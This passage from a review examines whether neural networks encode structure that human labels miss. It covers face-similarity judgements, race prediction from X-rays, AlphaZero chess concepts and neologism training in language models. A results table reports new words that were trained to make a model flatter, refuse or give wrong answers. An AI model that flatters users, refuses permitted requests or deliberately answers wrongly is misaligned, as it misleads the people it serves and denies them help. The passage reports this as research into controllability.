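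The predictor did much worse on the five sets from Peterson and colleagues that contain only one kind of thing, such as animals or vegetables, with a highest correlation of 0.541. This is probably because the original judgements included few comparisons within one category. If a tenth of the 1,854 objects were animals, only one random triplet in a thousand would consist entirely of animals. Whatever makes two animals alike to people would then have almost no effect on the judgements, and the 49 dimensions would not capture it. The networks may well contain this finer information, since other researchers have used network vectors to predict dimensions within a single category, objects that people can handle.

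Category labels explain human similarity judgements best when the images come from a broad collection, which is a problem for anyone using those judgements to search for structure beyond the labels. Broad collections are convenient, and networks predict judgements of them accurately, but collections in which every item has the same label leave more room for unlabelled structure. Researchers need to collect separate judgements for these single-label collections.

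### Whose judgements count

Averaging similarity judgements across people makes sense if they disagree only by chance. If groups of people attend to different properties, the average describes none of the groups exactly, and a network may share unlabelled structure with one group but not with another.

Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) designed their study of faces, *A View From Somewhere*, to keep such differences. They collected 638,180 odd-one-out judgements of 4,921 faces from 1,645 people and recorded who made each judgement. They then trained a network, without demographic labels, to turn photographs of faces into vectors that predict these judgements. The training pushed most of the numbers in the vectors towards zero, leaving 22 dimensions, eight of which were nearly duplicates of others.

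Many of these dimensions matched familiar labels, including male, female, Black, white, East Asian, elderly and young. Others corresponded to a wide face, balding or a smile, even though participants were told to ignore facial expressions. Most of the dimensions learned without labels were thus attributes that researchers already annotate. The selection of faces may partly explain this. Andrews and colleagues divided a larger collection into 56 groups by estimated age, gender and ethnicity, and drew from every group with equal probability, so their sample varied more along these attributes than a random one would.

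To model individual judges, the researchers gave each judge *a* a mask, a number *m_ak* between 0 and 1 for every dimension *k*. The similarity of faces *i* and *j* for that judge is

*sim_a*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *m_ak*² *w_ik w_jk*

where *w_ik* is the value of face *i* on dimension *k*. The mask applies to both faces, which is why it appears squared. A judge whose mask for age is 0.5 gives age a quarter of the weight that it has for a judge whose mask is 1.

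Models with masks matched or exceeded the noise ceiling, which applies only to models that give the same answer for every judge. The ceiling was 65.5%, the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer on 1,000 triplets with 22 to 25 judgements each. Suppose that half of the judges always go by age and the other half by hair, and that the two rules give different answers. No single answer is right more than half the time, but a model given the judge's identity can be right every time. Some of the disagreement counted as noise in a pooled ceiling may therefore be consistent differences between people.

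Colón and Rogers (2025), in *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects*, looked for groups of people who judge in similar ways. They generated pictures that varied in five properties with two values each. The faces varied in race, gender, age, urban or rural location, and time of day. Each participant made about 600 choices, enough to estimate a separate arrangement of the pictures for each person. Clustering these arrangements gave three groups of people for faces, and two each for places and objects. The table shows a classifier's accuracy, in per cent, at recovering each property from the arrangement of each of the three face groups. Chance is 50 per cent.

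| Property | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| Gender | 100 | 50 | 94 |
| Age | 99 | 53 | 70 |
| Location | 54 | 91 | 35 |
| Time of day | 59 | 82 | 49 |

If the label set consisted of race, gender and age, these labels would explain the first group's judgements almost completely, and a network that also encodes backgrounds would add little. The same network could explain a large unique variance in the second group's judgements. An average over everyone would fall somewhere in between, depending on how many people from each group took part.

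Clustering can produce groups even when people vary continuously, so Colón and Rogers checked whether the groups helped to predict new choices. For faces and objects, the arrangements of people in the same group predicted a participant's choices better than those of people in other groups. This was not true for places, so the grouping for places may not be meaningful. In all three cases, a participant's own arrangement was the best predictor, which suggests that people in the same group still differ in some consistent ways.

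Differences in experience may affect judgements too. In *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling* (Bao and Hasson, 2024), 24 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people rated the similarity of verbs in seven categories. Bao and Hasson used GloVe word vectors, which have 300 dimensions, and looked for the dimensions that best predicted each group's ratings. Their method, called pruning, is a crude form of reweighting in which every weight is either 0 or 1.

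They compared the numbers retained for the two groups with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 if two sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. For verbs about giving off light, such as "twinkle", the coefficient was 0.89. Blind and sighted people evidently judge these verbs by much the same information, even though the blind participants had never seen anything twinkle. The overlap was weaker for verbs of motion and for verbs about gaining knowledge, such as "learn". The numbers retained for the knowledge verbs also overlapped with those for verbs of seeing in sighted people (0.42), but hardly at all in blind people (0.04). Further analysis linked motion verbs more strongly to social and cognitive meanings in the blind group than in the sighted group.

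Some of these differences may come from the pruning. For verbs about touch, pruning improved predictions for words left out of the fit from 0.16 to 0.40 in the blind group and from 0.14 to 0.38 in the sighted group. For verbs about mechanical sounds, such as "beep", it did not improve these predictions in either group. The selection can also be unstable. For the knowledge verbs, pruning on all the ratings kept 25 numbers for blind people and 126 for sighted people, but the averages were 74 and 84 when Bao and Hasson repeated the pruning with one verb left out at a time. Pruning separately for two random halves of the sighted group would show how low the overlap can fall when there is no difference in experience.

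## Structure that people cannot name or perceive

Similarity judgements and learning tests can only reveal structure that people notice. If people pick the right picture in a matched-pair test more often than chance and the labels can explain, something in the pictures must separate the two ends of the dimension. If they fail, the dimension may be noise, but ten examples may also have been too few, the participants may have lacked the right training, or the property may be invisible.

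Suppose that half of all candidate dimensions are real, and that a dimension passes a test if people can learn it. If 60% of the real dimensions pass, and 5% of the spurious ones pass by luck, a dimension that passes has a 92% chance of being real, and one that fails still has a 30% chance. If people can perceive only a tenth of the real dimensions, failing the test lowers the chance that a dimension is real from 50% to 49%. People's failure to learn a dimension is therefore a poor reason to discard it, and this applies to the many model-specific dimensions that raters could not interpret.

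Other evidence can replace human recognition. A dimension may predict a fact recorded independently of the picture. Examples of the dimension may help a person or another network do better on new cases. An experimenter can also vary the property directly, as Ramos and colleagues did with JPEG compression.

### Race in medical images

In the best-known case of prediction, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, from X-rays and other scans. Networks trained on chest X-rays from one collection scored 0.91 to 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on collections from other hospitals. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

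Radiologists generally believed that race could not be identified from a chest X-ray. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, on 480 chest X-rays. They did barely better than chance at identifying race. A linear probe on the vectors of CheXzero, a network trained on X-rays and their written reports, scored 0.78 for Black patients. The cue is evidently not obvious to experts, but these radiologists had no training for the task and might have learned it from examples.

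Gichoya and colleagues tested whether known differences between patient groups could explain the result. The table compares predictions based on these differences with predictions based on images.

| Information used to predict race | Score |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
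| Chest X-ray without its brightest areas, such as bone (Black patients) | 0.96 |

Models still predicted race better than chance from chest X-rays shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. They also stayed accurate after filtering had removed so much coarse structure that the radiologists on the research team could not tell that the images were X-rays. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. The signal is therefore spread across the image, and no single body part accounts for it.

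These controls rule out only explanations that someone thought of and had data on. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of such features could be partly responsible. A network they trained on data in which diseases were equally common across groups also scored only 0.75, which fits less well with their other results.

Later work traced part of the signal to how hospitals make the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews two such findings. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) reports predicting race from the number of pixels at each brightness level, without using the pixels' positions. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) reports that technical settings, such as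 the angle of the view, contribute a good deal to the signal.

Sutariya and Petersen then altered the images. They trained networks to detect diseases in X-rays from a Boston hospital, froze the networks, and trained a race classifier on the vectors they produced. On X-rays from Stanford, cropping the images to the lungs lowered the race score from 0.623 to 0.593 and hardly changed the diagnosis score (0.742 to 0.738). Blanking out everything outside the lungs lowered the race score further, to 0.566, but the diagnosis score also fell, to 0.696. Evening out the local contrast, which changes how many pixels there are at each brightness, left the race score at 0.624. The score should have fallen if the race signal came entirely from these brightness counts, although a limited adjustment may preserve much of the information in them.

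*RadDiff*, which describes differences between sets of radiology images, also attributes race prediction to how the images were made, not to anatomy. But it can only report differences it can put into words. On a benchmark with known differences, its first answer was right 47% of the time, and only 23% for the hardest cases, so it could easily miss a subtle anatomical difference.

The explanation may also vary between types of scan. For heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race predictions were weaker, carried over poorly to other institutions, and seemed to depend on known confounders. For heart MRI scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* finds most of the signal outside the heart, in image artefacts and the fat under the skin. Neither explanation seems to fit *Not Color Blind* (2021), which reports predicting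 race from black-and-white maps of retinal blood vessels.

Even a strong signal may have little effect on a diagnosis. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used regression to subtract race from the vectors of six networks. Linear probes had detected race with an average score of 0.83, but removing it lowered the score for detecting medical findings by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to detect (0.77), yet removing it lowered the findings score by 12 times as much. A nonlinear probe could still recover race from the resulting vectors with a score of 0.91, so this result applies only to linear use.

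In all these studies, race was a labelled attribute, because patients had reported it and the researchers trained classifiers on those reports. But people could not point to a visible cue for it. Without the reports, someone might have found the same direction in a residual, shown radiologists images from both ends of it, and dismissed it because the radiologists saw no difference.

Other records could serve the same purpose. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker et al., 2023) mentions networks that predict smoking and blood pressure from retinal photographs, and pain from knee X-rays. If an unnamed dimension predicts such a fact in patients from new hospitals, it is unlikely to be noise, but the prediction does not show what in the image carries the information.

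### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess allows a different test, because a network that plays better than any human may use concepts that people could learn from it. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, which a tree search uses to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of the network's representations correspond to concepts that chess players already have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searched for concepts that players lack.

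They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, the search provides the line of play that AlphaZero prefers, along with some inferior lines. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction *v* in one layer that separates them:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v*·*z_t*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z_t*⁻ at every step *t*

Here *z_t*⁺ is the network's vector for the position after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z_t*⁻ is the corresponding vector for an inferior line. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v*, sets most entries to zero. As written, a *v* of all zeros would satisfy the condition, so a working version has to require some minimum difference. Reversing the inequality finds plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. This requires no human labels, because the search determines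 which line is better.

Many directions found this way apply to only a single position. To filter these out, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They collected positions that satisfied the inequalities for *v*. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's positions improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

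The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues computed the main directions of variation in the network's vectors for positions from grandmaster games, and did the same for AlphaZero's own games. They then approximated *v* by a weighted sum of the first *k* directions from each set:

novelty = (squared error with human directions) − (squared error with AlphaZero directions)

They kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every value of *k* they tried, which eliminated another 27.1%. About 17 out of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters. The novelty score is only a rough guide, because the concepts came from AlphaZero's games, which gave directions from those games an advantage in reconstructing them. A grandmaster may also understand an idea that rarely appears in grandmaster games.

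Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles for the same ones. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
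| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time, so the evidence for learning is fairly good but not overwhelming.

The grandmasters' improvement is weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts. They may simply have realised that the puzzles called for unnatural-looking moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players this strong, who routinely look for such moves. The experiment with student networks controlled for general improvement by training on random positions, but the one with grandmasters had no such control. A larger study could add one by having some players study solutions for one concept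 and then testing them on another.

The concepts were also hard to put into words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king's defences, then retreats, and later gives up its queen for a long-term advantage. In another for the same concept, it makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and defensive goals, but admit that it is not clear exactly what the examples have in common. The individual ideas were familiar, but AlphaZero combined them in a new way. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

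### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues remark that describing a new concept in ordinary language will always make it resemble old ones, because the words already stand for old ideas. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make a similar, more general argument in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*. They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, so understanding a machine requires a way to refer to its concepts, and they argue that existing vocabulary is not enough. They propose inventing new words (neologisms) that are general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to be informative. In their demonstrations, they used one new word to control the length of a language model's answers and another to make its answers more varied. These demonstrations show that the technique works, but they do not support the premise, because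 English can already describe both properties.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the technique more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. The method adds one new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's input vector, its embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Each training prompt is a question followed by a request for the kind of answer the new word describes, and the target is an answer with the desired property. Training makes such answers more likely and ordinary answers less likely.

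They trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, on 2,100 examples for each of seven properties and tested it on 100 new questions. The score is

(result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. Using the new word closed 98% of this gap, bringing the average answer down to about two sentences.

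Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma what each new word meant. It gave synonyms and answered 12 questions, and a second model summarised its replies in a longer description. To check these meanings, the researchers put them into the prompt in place of the new word. The table gives the percentage of the gap that each version closed. Values above 100 mean the answers went beyond the training examples.

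| Property | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answer | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answer | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

Some synonyms worked although they made little sense to people. In an early experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model from the same company, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". But "record", another synonym Gemma listed for single-sentence answers, did not shorten answers.

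These synonyms are a small example of structure that people would not have guessed. "Lack" and brevity are both familiar concepts, but few people would expect the word to make a model's answers brief. Only an intervention, putting the word into a prompt and measuring the answers, revealed the connection. Hewitt notes in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that asking Gemma directly for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same terse tone, and that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned from data.

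Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a property that people cannot perceive. They trained a new word to elicit answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. The word succeeded for 67% of questions, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Length may explain part of this result, since 63% of the new word's answers also counted as short. People could hardly tell from reading an answer whether it meets the criterion, although they can state the criterion in a sentence.

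The method needs examples of a property before it can learn a word for it, so it cannot discover unlabelled structure by itself. It could be used after a discovery, by training a new word on the texts that score highest on a residual dimension. The word could then be used to produce more such texts, and the model's description of it could be tested in the same way.

### Artefacts, longer phrases and stand-ins for concepts

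Sceptics can accept all these results and still doubt that networks have concepts beyond human vocabulary. They might argue, for example, that the regularities are artefacts of the dataset. This is hard to rule out for the medical images. Success at a second hospital is evidence against a quirk of the first, but hospitals may share habits, such as which patients they X-ray in bed. As with JPEG compression, such an artefact would still be a real signal, but it would reflect how people made the images rather than the patients' bodies. Chess is less vulnerable to this objection because AlphaZero generated its own games and the rules determine who wins.

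Another reply is that existing words are enough if the description is longer. The table above supports this, since most of the difference between new words and long descriptions comes from one property, the frequent use of "like". For the other six, the long descriptions averaged 92% and the new words 90%. However, all seven properties had simple English descriptions to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about properties that don't. A long description may also be accurate without helping anyone recognise the property. For example, "the proportion of pixels at each brightness level" describes a signal that predicts race, but a radiologist could not use that description to recognise the signal by eye.

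A more philosophical objection is that networks do not learn concepts at all. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) argues that a concept must connect flexibly to other concepts. Someone who has the concept of a dog can relate it to legs, fur and ears, draw inferences from these connections, and add new ones. Networks trained towards a single fixed objective probably lack this flexibility, so Boge attributes only "functional concept proxies" to them. A proxy plays the same causal role as a concept within a certain set of tasks, but fails to in at least one task outside that set. For example, a network might classify photographs of dogs perfectly and still fail at a new problem that depends on knowing that dogs have legs.

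Under Boge's definition, a proxy can succeed at tasks where no human concept does. Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019 that image classifiers use predictive patterns that people do not, such as certain textures. Freiesleben concludes from this and other evidence that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. For Freiesleben, a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it effectively. The AlphaZero concepts meet this standard only in part, because grandmasters seem able to use some of them but nobody has explained them well.

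Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" problem arises when a network succeeds because it has picked up a feature that holds generally but that people have no concept for. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from the people around it. Researchers use "Clever Hans" for the opposite case, networks that succeed through quirks of their data. AlphaFold2 may be an example of Boge's problem. In a 2020 competition, it predicted the shapes of proteins to within experimental accuracy in two thirds of cases, but it does not directly explain how a protein's sequence determines its shape.

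A feature that depends on one hospital's equipment and a feature that reflects the patient's body may look equally meaningless to a person inspecting the examples that activate each one most strongly. Scanning the same patients on different machines would separate the two, even if no radiologist ever learned to see the difference. The equipment feature should stop predicting when the machine changes, while the body feature should continue to predict.
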